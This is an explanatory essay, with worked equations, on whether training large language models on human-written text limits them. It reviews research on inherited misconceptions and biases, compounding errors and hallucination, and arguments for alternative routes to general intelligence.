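# Are Large Language Models a Suboptimal Route to General Intelligence? The Case That Human Data Limits Them

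## The claim, and how language models are trained

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It produces text by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, most of which people wrote, and then adjust it in several further rounds of training. Many developers expect this approach, carried far enough, to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

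Some prominent researchers disagree. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that scaling language models (more data, bigger networks, more computing power) will not by itself reach human level. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the "age of scaling" has given way to a new age of research. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 overview of the dissenters, reports both views but also notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The objection examined here concerns the data. Critics say that a model that learns from human writing picks up what people know, along with what they get wrong, and has no obvious way to get further.

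### Three claims that can come apart

That objection combines three claims. The ceiling claim is that training on human data cannot take a system far beyond human ability. The inherited-error claim is that such training gives the system human mistakes and biases. The better-route claim is that some method other than language modelling would reach general intelligence sooner, more cheaply or more reliably.

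Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false. A model trained on a library with every mistake removed would have no errors to inherit, but it might still be limited to what the library's writers knew. If every rival method stopped even earlier, language modelling would remain the best route. Another model might prove theorems no mathematician has proved, because a proof checker corrects its attempts, but repeat a popular misconception about diet because nothing corrects it there. That model would have inherited errors without hitting a ceiling, at least in mathematics. If a language model reached general intelligence with its errors corrected along the way, but ten years after another method could have done it for a tenth of the money, only the claim that a better route exists would be true.

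The claims also require different evidence. If a language model proved even one theorem beyond human reach, that would undermine the strict form of the ceiling claim but not the inherited-error claim. The better-route claim is a comparison, so a list of language models' failures cannot establish it. Establishing it requires a rival that does better, or at least a good reason to expect one.

### What counts as general intelligence

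A workable definition of general intelligence is the ability to perform at least as well as a skilled person on nearly all intellectual work, including tasks new to the system. People who accept something like this definition still disagree about whether broad skill or the ability to handle new tasks matters more.

The technology site TechSpot describes AGI as "systems that match or surpass human cognition", a standard based on performance, regardless of how the system acquired its skills. François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC puzzles (small visual problems designed to resist memorisation), judges intelligence entirely by how a system handles novelty. In a June 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he defined general intelligence as the ability to approach any problem and "very quickly master it using very little data". The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether a model that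 had taken over every remote job would still be merely memorising. Chollet replied that it could be, as long as the jobs never changed.

Driving illustrates the difference between a performance standard and Chollet's. One person passed a driving test after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones. That mileage is irrelevant under a performance standard but counts heavily against the system under Chollet's. But Waymo's models learn from experience and are not language models, so needing huge amounts of data is hardly unique to systems that learn from human text.

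Which claim matters more depends on how general intelligence is defined. If it is defined by performance, the ceiling claim is the more serious, because a system that can be trained to the required standard on every task qualifies, however inefficient the training. If it is defined by fast learning, the better-route claim becomes stronger, because the amount of text used in pretraining already counts against language models. Chollet did name a result that would shift his view. If a model of the language-model type scored 80% on ARC, he said, the field would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI, provided nobody had trained the model on material that anticipated the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), reported a verified 97.5% for that model on the first version of ARC. That score is above his threshold, but whether his proviso holds is harder to establish, because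 it depends on what the model was trained on.

### What people supply at each training stage

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer gathers web pages, digitised books, computer code and other documents, cuts them into tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and has the network assign a probability to each token given the ones before it. The measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity:

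$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent changes the parameters a little at a time in whatever direction lowers $L$. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, but no model can reach that on real text, because writers are not perfectly predictable.

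Suppose that "The capital of Australia is" occurs 100 times in the training text, with nothing earlier in the passage to tell a careful writer from a careless one. Seventy writers continue with "Canberra" and thirty with "Sydney". A model that gives the two cities probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss on that token of $-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.61$. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 is closer to the truth, but its loss is $-(0.7 \ln 0.99 + 0.3 \ln 0.01) \approx 1.39$, more than twice as high. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards 0.7 and 0.3. It trains the model to match what people write, which favours true answers only to the extent that people write them. This is a simple example of the inherited-error claim, although the model still ranks Canberra first.

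In pretraining, people supply the text, nearly all of which they wrote for other purposes, and engineers decide which of it to keep. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the token that comes next. This is why researchers usually call pretraining self-supervised.

The result is a base model, which is awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model to reproduce example answers that people have written to a range of requests, typically with the same cross-entropy loss applied only to the answer. Other models now write some of these examples, but they learned from human text too, so the human contribution is still there indirectly. Fine-tuning is still imitation, but of fewer people, whom the developer has chosen more carefully.

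In preference training (RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback), people supply ratings. A rater sees two of the model's answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer then commonly fits a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$ such that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

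Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a score, then shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. Models increasingly do some of the rating as well. Unlike in fine-tuning, the language model writes the answers itself, so it can produce one that no person would have written. That answer is reinforced only if the rater, or the network standing in for the rater, gives it a high score.

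Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires people to supply problems and a way of checking solutions. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each attempt as right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model a solution. The checker may be a set of unit tests for a piece of code, a proof checker, or a list of known answers. The choice matters for the ceiling claim because a proof checker accepts any valid proof, including one that no mathematician would have thought of. With a list of known answers, the model can succeed only by reaching answers people already knew, although it may find its own way to them.

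The usual description of how these systems learn, "supervised learning from human text", thus fits supervised fine-tuning exactly, pretraining loosely, and the two reinforcement learning stages not at all. The computer scientist Richard Sutton makes much the same distinction in a set of lecture slides, *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*. He writes that supervised learning "learns from special training data", whereas reinforcement learning involves experience, meaning the sensations and actions of an agent's ordinary interaction with the world. Pretraining consists of prediction, but it doesn't involve experience in this sense, because a web page does not change in response to anything the model does. A model that submits a proof and gets a verdict back does have a limited kind of experience. However, it started from a base model trained on human text, and it is disputed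 how much of its eventual skill the base model already had.

### The argument of "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by Silver and Sutton, is the best-known statement of the case against human data. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's top players, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They wrote it as a chapter for an MIT Press book, *Designing an Intelligence*, and it was circulating by April 2025, when Crouse (2025) reported on it in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us*. Their argument has four premises.

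1. Useful human data are nearly used up. Developers have already consumed most of the sources good enough to improve a strong system, or soon will, and progress from supervised learning on human data alone is slowing.
2. Discoveries lie outside the data. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs are by their nature things that people have not yet written down.
3. Human judgement of actions caps performance. If an expert decides in advance whether an action is good, the system cannot learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate.
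4. Imitated reasoning carries old fallacies. An agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through animism. With the thought of 1,000 years ago it might have appealed to God, and with that of 300 years ago to Newtonian mechanics.

Silver and Sutton conclude that agents should learn mostly from their own experience, over long periods, and from grounded rewards, which are signals based on what happens after an action. People can still provide these signals. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports that it was good supplies a grounded reward, while an expert who approves the recipe after only reading it is prejudging the result.

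The premises apply to different training stages. Running out of data is a problem for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and the limits of the expert's judgement are a problem for preference training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids most of these problems, and Silver and Sutton treat it as support for their argument. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. However, they extend their worry about old fallacies to systems trained "to match human expert answers", which would include those whose checker is only a list of such answers.

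They are less clear about how strict this limit is. Early on they write that imitation "in isolation" probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence in many important areas, which leaves open whether imitation combined with something else could. Later they write, without qualification, that agents built around human data "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Their premises better support the more cautious claim. Human data can't contain a proof of an unproved theorem, but a system trained on that data might still find one by combining known results in ways nobody has tried. They also claim that progress is slowing, but give no measurement of it.

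Physicists moved beyond Newtonian mechanics through experiments, as Silver and Sutton stress, but they had also spent years learning it from other people's books. The example is a good reason to add direct experience of the world to what a system learns from text, but not to replace the text.

Silver and Sutton largely accept this. Reinforcement learning in simulators had already mastered Go, chess, poker and StarCraft II by the time language models took over, and they concede that it never moved from closed problems with a single precise reward to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. Human data supplied that generality, but they argue that in turning to it the field gave up a system's ability to discover knowledge for itself. They want to combine the two, and expect "a small amount of human data" to guide a large amount of autonomous learning. On the better-route claim, then, they propose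 a successor to language models that keeps much of what human data provided. They also acknowledge that experience in the physical world, such as a drug trial, takes time, which bears on whether their route would be sooner or cheaper. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the programme. According to *Learning from experience* (2026), its stated aim is an endlessly learning superintelligence.

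### Diverted effort and expert opinion

Chollet had a different complaint in the 2024 interview, that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He called them an off-ramp on the path to AGI and blamed OpenAI for setting the field back by perhaps five to ten years. He said its example led the leading companies to stop publishing their research, and the excitement it created drew money and people into language models and away from everything else. He also said that AI progressed faster in 2015 or 2016, when a thousandth as many people worked on it, because they were exploring more directions.

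This version of the better-route claim could be true even if language models have no ceiling, because it concerns where the effort would otherwise have gone. That also makes it very hard to test, since nobody can rerun the decade with the money spread differently. Chollet supported it with recollection and judgement, but gave no figures on how research output had changed. His preferred route is a system that searches through possible programs until it finds one that fits the problem. Such a search can work from one or two examples, but the number of combinations to try quickly becomes enormous, so he wants deep learning to guide it. Large language models are an advanced form of the component he needs for that, which makes the loss look smaller than he suggests. "We have the memory," he told Patel. "We don't have the intelligence yet." By 2026, the money was also less concentrated than he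 described. Billions were going to start-ups working on alternatives, and Google DeepMind was building its own world models.

Patel raised the optimists' view that the missing piece was fairly simple, and that reinforcement learning could supply it by encouraging lines of reasoning that turn out to be correct. Chollet thought this would be the hard part and called it an empirical question. Within months OpenAI released its first reasoning models, trained in roughly this way, so Chollet's description of what language models do predates the current form of the last training stage.

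For expert opinion, people usually cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) published the results that March in a report by a panel of 24 researchers. Of the respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed in yielding AGI. The survey had 475 participants. About a fifth were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America.

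TechSpot presented the 76% figure as the view of 475 researchers, but AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, so the 76% is a share of those who chose the AGI questions, probably well short of the full 475. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentioned only language models, although AAAI had asked about current approaches of every kind. A result from the reasoning questions is more directly relevant to the claim that there is a better route. Of those who answered, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic (based on explicit rules and logic).

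These survey answers are the opinions of a mostly academic group, collected at some point between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, when reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was just reaching commercial models. Two respondents who expected the same future might have given opposite answers if one counted this method among "current AI approaches" and the other saw it as the new idea the field needed.

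## Which human mistakes a model copies from text and which it averages out

Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) call human data "bounded by the knowledge of its creators" in *Echo*, a paper on training coding assistants. But a pretraining corpus has millions of creators, who know different things and make different mistakes. When a model learns from everyone at once, some of those mistakes cancel out and others become stronger than they were in the text.

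### A mixture of writers

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, express the target of pretraining as a mixture of writers:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} g(i \mid x)\, f_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is the continuation, $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that writer $i$ would produce $y$, and $g(i \mid x)$ is the probability, given $x$, that $i$ is the writer. A model with the lowest possible loss would reproduce $\bar f$, which need not resemble any single writer's distribution. If someone asked such a model the same medical question ten times, the answers might match what six doctors, three worried patients and a seller of herbal remedies would have written.

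The weights $g$ depend on the context. If the text so far reads like a pharmacology textbook, most of the weight falls on people who write such textbooks. If it reads like a gossip forum, the weight moves to the forum's users, who make more mistakes and different ones. A base model's accuracy on a subject therefore varies with the kind of document the prompt resembles.

Averaging on its own cannot lift a model above its best source. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this for the case where every writer is equally likely to have answered any given question. If each answer is given a score, the expected score of the mixture the model learns is the average of the writers' scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit them exactly, so more text or a bigger network would not help. It supports the ceiling claim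 for pretraining only when the system samples answers from the learned mixture without altering it, which it does not have to do.

### Scattered errors cancel and shared errors grow

Most systems have a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the system picks a token. If the model gives option $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the system picks option $i$ with probability

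$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature below 1 shifts probability from unlikely options to likely ones, and in the limit as $T$ approaches 0, the model always picks the most likely option.

Suppose, as an illustration, that 60% of writers answer a question correctly and the other 40% split evenly over four wrong answers. At temperature 1, the model is right 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the formula squares each probability, giving 0.36 for the right answer and 0.01 for each wrong one. The right answer's share is then $0.36/0.40$, or 90%. If the model always picks its most probable answer, it is right every time.

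Now suppose 70% of writers share one misconception and the other 30% are right. Squaring these shares gives 0.49 and 0.09, so the same change of temperature cuts accuracy from 30% to $0.09/0.58$, or about 16%. Always choosing the most likely answer cuts accuracy to zero.

| Illustrative split of writers | Right at temperature 1 | Right at temperature 0.5 | Right when taking the top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
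| 60% right, 40% spread over four wrong answers | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 30% right, 70% spread over ten wrong answers | 30% | 65% | 100% |
| 30% right, 70% agreed on one wrong answer | 30% | 16% | 0% |

In each of the last two rows, 70% of the writers are wrong, and the rows differ only in whether those writers agree on the same wrong answer. At low temperature, a model tends to give the most common answer, so it can be right even when most writers are wrong, as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

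With real text, the vote is less straightforward because a model picks tokens rather than whole answers, so two wordings of the correct answer can split its support. One remedy is to sample many complete answers and keep the most common conclusion. Abreu and colleagues cite two earlier papers in which such majority voting improved performance.

### Chess models stronger than the players they learned from

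Zhang and colleagues tested the voting effect on chess, where ratings give a standard measure of skill. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess, written out as text, and trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to predict the next character. Each model trained only on games by players rated below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received no rules, no view of the board and no information about the players' strength. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

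At a temperature of 0.001, where a model in practice plays its top choice, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. They beat their limits only at low temperatures, as the theory predicted. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Blunders would explain this pattern. Weak players make reasonable moves for a while and then make a losing mistake, but their mistakes differ, so the model gives each one a low probability.

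The model limited to 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were too uniform. They found that players' choices in common positions varied less in the 1500 set than in the 1300 set, and less in the 1300 set than in the 1000 set. In their view, random slips largely explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the gap between players rated 1500 and 2000. Players rated 1500 presumably share the same blind spots, which voting cannot remove.

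This explanation is plausible but not yet proven. The variety measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where almost every position occurs only once, and the limits changed the players' skill as well as their variety. The researchers did separate skill from variety in a toy classification task with five simulated labellers, and the model beat the best labeller when the labellers' errors differed widely and the temperature was low.

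The chess result refutes only the strictest version of the ceiling claim, that a system trained only to imitate can never outperform everyone it imitates. It leaves open whether such a system can find solutions beyond a human expert, which matters most for general intelligence. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that it can. Their models ended up slightly weaker than Stockfish's lowest tested level, and someone in the training data had probably already played most of the good moves, at least in common positions.

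### When the people who know write more

Non-experts often share their misconceptions, so voting alone would make a model worse on many subjects. Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model can outdo its sources. To test these, they copied the structure of a real database of facts and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. They then simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, and trained small language models on what the experts wrote.

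Voting worked as expected in this setting. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most likely answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

Selection is another route, and it works through the weights $g$. If people who know a subject write more about it, correct text can outnumber false text even though most people are wrong. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model trained on two writers, $a$ and $b$, can beat both only if

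$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x$ is a writer's score on question $x$. In words, whoever is better on a question must tend to be the one writing about it. To return to the illustration, suppose that the 30% of people who are right each write four times as much on the subject as the 70% who are wrong. About 63% of the text is then correct, and a temperature of 0.5 raises accuracy to about 75% when it would otherwise have lowered it to 16%.

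In the experiment, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, yet models trained on text from enough experts came close to perfect accuracy, provided the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about other subjects. In real text, how closely writers stick to what they know probably varies by subject. Physicists write most of what exists on quantum field theory, but almost anyone may write about diet or the causes of crime. This suggests that errors copied from text should be most common in subjects that many non-experts write about.

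The remaining route is to combine facts from different experts. Suppose one expert knows which country a person was born in and another knows that country's currency, but nobody knows both. A one-billion-parameter model correctly answered 34% of questions that required combining two such facts, compared with 20% for simple guessing shortcuts. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact first. These answers are new in the sense that no single source could have given them, though the facts behind them all came from sources. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

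Disagreement between writers is not always a sign that some of them are mistaken. They may disagree about a drug dose because they have different patients in mind. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a theoretical paper, measures this with a "reliability ceiling",

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer and $I(X;Y)$ is the part of it that the question resolves. If the question omits the patient's weight, lowering the temperature only gives the dose for the most common kind of patient. Asking for the weight solves the problem. Where the answer depends on taste, no added fact can settle it. Majumdar's ceiling applies to any system that sees only the question, whatever it learned from, so it is not a limit of human data. For formal proofs and fully specified code, $R^*$ is 1 and there is no such limit.

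### Predicting a writer can be harder than being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists the product of two primes and then the primes, such as "10403, 101, 103". The writer chose 101 and 103 and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right gets 10403 first and can predict the rest only by factoring it. Similarly, the writer of a scientific paper's results section reports what an experiment showed, but a model would have to work that out from the description of the method. Human error is also harder to predict than to commit, because a good predictor must infer which mistake a particular person would make. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress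 who accurately reproduces her character's mistakes but is not necessarily as prone to error herself.

Yudkowsky concludes that pretraining keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. This is a good answer to the argument that a system trained on human text has no reason to become more capable than the people who wrote it. But a network may be unable to make the improvements that training rewards. He himself says that GPT models will not factor large numbers. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the argument gives no reason to think a network of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, could predict extremely well. Another disputed his claim that the training task is harder than being a human, arguing that a brain also tries to predict its surroundings and that this task has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky replied that he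 had meant only to rebut the claim that imitation keeps a model at the level of its text.

Predicting text well is also different from answering questions well. As a commenter noted, text that no human source would produce counts as a prediction error. Even a base model with superhuman inference would therefore continue documents the way people do, mistakes included. It might answer a question correctly only when the document seems to come from a careful writer. If so, at least some inherited errors do not reflect missing knowledge, and later training could remove them by changing which writer the model imitates.

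### Misconceptions and cognitive biases in trained models

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built the best-known test of shared misconceptions, TruthfulQA, in 2021. It has 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a popular belief, for example about health or the law. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family, as one would expect if models that predict text better also predict popular myths better. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by filtering out most of the questions that GPT-3 reliably got right when they compiled about half the set. The test therefore shows that models copy misconceptions, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

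TruthfulQA's questions and reference answers have been public for five years, so they are very probably in the training data of current models. A high score today might reflect memorized answers more than a general resistance to myths. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is still informative because it gives separate results for different training stages. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than its predecessor's base model, and most of the improvement came after preference training. This suggests that models pick up popular misconceptions in pretraining and that later training can suppress many of them. However, raters can correct only the misconceptions they do not share, and they have their own biases.

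Cognitive biases, systematic departures from rational judgement, may be harder to remove. In the framing effect, for instance, people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether such biases in language models come from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning.

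The study used a method called cross-tuning. It took two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on both of the sets of example answers that developers had used to fine-tune them, Tulu-2 and Flan. It ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds. Models fine-tuned on the same set should have similar biases if the biases came from the examples, while models built on the same base should have similar biases if they came from pretraining.

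To measure a bias, the researchers gave the model two versions of a prompt, one neutral and one designed to trigger the bias. For anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just mentioned, the neutral version asked what share of a budget to allocate. The other version first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. The difference between the answers gave a score from −1 to 1, where positive values meant the bias that people typically show. Each model's profile consisted of its scores on 32 biases.

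The profiles grouped more closely by base model than by fine-tuning set. On a standard measure of how cleanly points divide into groups, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104, by fine-tuning set 0.028 and at random 0.014. Versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of a model's biases and that fine-tuning only adjusts them.

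The evidence is good on where the differences between these models come from, but weaker on whether the biases came from human writers. Even the better grouping is loose, at 0.104. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in training text, so "pretraining" here covers more than human data, though the Llama and Mistral results make architecture a less likely explanation. Some bias scores were also negative, which should not happen if a model is simply copying people. After its original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.13 on the certainty effect, the human tendency to overvalue a sure thing, and −0.32 on one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

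The method also finds only differences between base models, so it would miss a bias that every model absorbed to the same degree because nearly all human text contains it. These shared biases are where the inherited-error claim most needs evidence. Testing for one would require a model pretrained on text without the bias, and Itzhak and colleagues did not pretrain any models because of the cost.

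The experiment used models with 7 to 11 billion parameters and examined only supervised fine-tuning. Current systems go through much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, which may change how much of a base model's profile survives.

### Whether small errors compound over long answers

Another argument predicts trouble even for a model that rarely makes mistakes. In LeCun's well-known version, each token has a small probability $e$ of taking the answer off course. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct throughout is then

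$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.001$, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. If the formula held, language models could never do long pieces of work reliably.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post who agreed with LeCun explained how one mistake by a model can lead to more. During pretraining, a model sees only contexts that people wrote, but when it generates text, its own output becomes part of the context. In a chess commentary, it may write that the queen was captured when it was not, and then continue as though it had been. Chess books do not contain this kind of mistake, so the model now has a context unlike anything in its training text, which makes further mistakes more likely.

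Researchers had studied this problem in imitation learning, where a system such as a self-driving car learns by copying an expert's actions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate a bound from Ross and Bagnell (2010). Let $J$ be the expected total score over $H$ steps, $R$ the largest possible total, and $\varepsilon$ the rate at which the learner departs from the expert in situations that the expert would encounter. Then, up to a constant factor,

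$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{learner}) \lesssim R\,H\,\varepsilon$$

If each step is worth up to one point, then $R = H$ and the loss can grow with $H^2$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and the task has 1,000 steps. The learner has about a 10% chance of making a mistake somewhere. If that mistake ruins everything after it, the learner loses 500 points on average, for an expected loss of about 50. If each mistake lost only the point for its own step, the expected loss would be 0.1. Ross and Bagnell showed that the quadratic loss can occur even in a world with three states. This is a worst case in which the learner never recovers.

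LeCun's formula makes the same assumption, and also assumes that $e$ is the same for every token and that errors are independent. None of these assumptions fits language well. Many tokens are nearly certain given what came before, while a few involve a real decision. Allowing for recovery changes the result even more. For example, if $e$ stays at 0.001 and each token after a mistake has a 5% chance of correcting it, the probability that the answer is on course at any given point settles at $0.05/(0.05+0.001)$, or about 98%, however long the answer gets.

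Two commenters on Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether models notice and fix their own mistakes. One argued that ChatGPT could reread its work and fix an error much as a person does. The other had tried this with chess and found that the model almost never withdrew an illegal move unless he told it the move was illegal. Both were describing models from 2023. Pretraining text contains few examples of self-correction, since people usually delete their mistakes before they publish. Reinforcement learning on checked attempts does reward self-correction, because an attempt that recovers from an error can still pass the check.

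Foster and colleagues showed that errors need not compound, even without self-correction. They studied imitation with the logarithmic loss, which language models use, and proved that the number of demonstrations a learner needs does not have to grow with the length of the task. The proof assumes that the total score stays within a fixed range, that the same network makes every decision, as in a language model, and that this network can represent the expert exactly. The result holds because the logarithmic loss, added up over a sequence, measures how well the learner matches whole sequences, not just single steps.

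Their experiments supported the theory and showed where it stops applying. When a simulated walking figure and an Atari game-player learned by imitation, the gap between learner and expert did not widen as the tasks got longer. It did widen when a transformer learned to close sequences of brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute the widening to the fact that longer sequences need a more complex network to represent the expert.

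No language model of practical size can represent everything on the internet exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure the squared distance between the distribution of sequences a model generates and the true one. If the best model available has a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$, next-token training can produce one with a squared distance of about $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the sequence length, so the error can grow with length until it reaches its maximum. They also prove that no training objective that adds up a loss token by token can avoid this in the worst case. The training data contain enough information to avoid it, but the method that does so in theory requires an impractical amount of computation.

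Compounding errors are therefore a weakness of next-token prediction, but they do not come from the faults of human writers. A model too small for its task would drift the same way even if a perfect author had written its training text. A larger model reduces $\varepsilon$ and postpones the problem. This makes the argument more relevant to the better-route claim than to the other two, and even there it applies equally to robots and other systems that learn by copying sequences of actions. A model without compounding errors would still only match the writers it learned from, including any misconceptions they share.

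How far errors spread also depends on the task, and Majumdar classifies tasks by how strongly the parts of a correct output depend on one another. He proves an upper limit on the accumulated error when the dependence is mostly local, and a lower limit when distant parts depend on each other. He treats code as mostly local and creative writing as long-range, which is debatable, since a function defined at the top of a program may matter a thousand lines later. He also shows that periodically correcting the text with a perfect checker reduces the accumulated error. Compilers and tests are imperfect checkers for code, but the writer of a long historical essay has nothing comparable.

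## Hallucination: how far the data are to blame

Language models also state falsehoods that no writer believed. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. Probably no web page gives any of those dates as his birthday, so the model is unlikely to have copied them.

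Researchers call such an answer a hallucination, meaning a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. It can have at least three sources. The training text may contain the falsehood, as with the popular misconceptions that models repeat. The text may mention a fact too rarely for the model to learn it, or not at all. Finally, later training and the tests developers use to choose between models may reward a guess more than an admission of ignorance. Only the first of these is a human error that the model inherits. Kalai and colleagues discuss it briefly, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", but most of their argument is about rare facts and rewarded guesses.

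### Why true text still produces false answers

The argument starts from an ideal case in which every training document is valid. Each string in a finite set of plausible strings of text is either valid (in $V$) or an error (in $E$). After pretraining, the model gives each string $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$. Its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it gives to strings in $E$.

Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. The test-taker sees a string and labels it as valid or as an error. Half the strings come from the same distribution as the training text, and the other half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if it labels a string valid whenever $\hat p(x)$ is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of strings it labels wrongly,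 then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ is the gap between the model's total probability for strings above the threshold and the training distribution's.

The proof treats strings above and below the threshold separately. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. If the model gives an error a probability above $1/|E|$, it mislabels that error and generates it at least twice as often as the test contains it. Below the threshold, only valid strings are mislabeled. When $\delta$ is small, the model gives the strings below the threshold about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The valid strings among them each get at most $1/|E|$, so together they account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that total, and the rest must go to errors.

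For example, suppose people always state a certain person's birthday when it comes up, but the model's training sample doesn't include it. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Because the model has no information about the date, it gives each one a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date an error, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The bound is then $2 \times 0.5 - 2/364 - 0$, or about 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, about 99.7%.

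A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration. A calibrated forecaster's probabilities match frequencies, so it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. If a model gave its favoured strings too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would lower the cross-entropy loss, and gradient descent would usually find that improvement.

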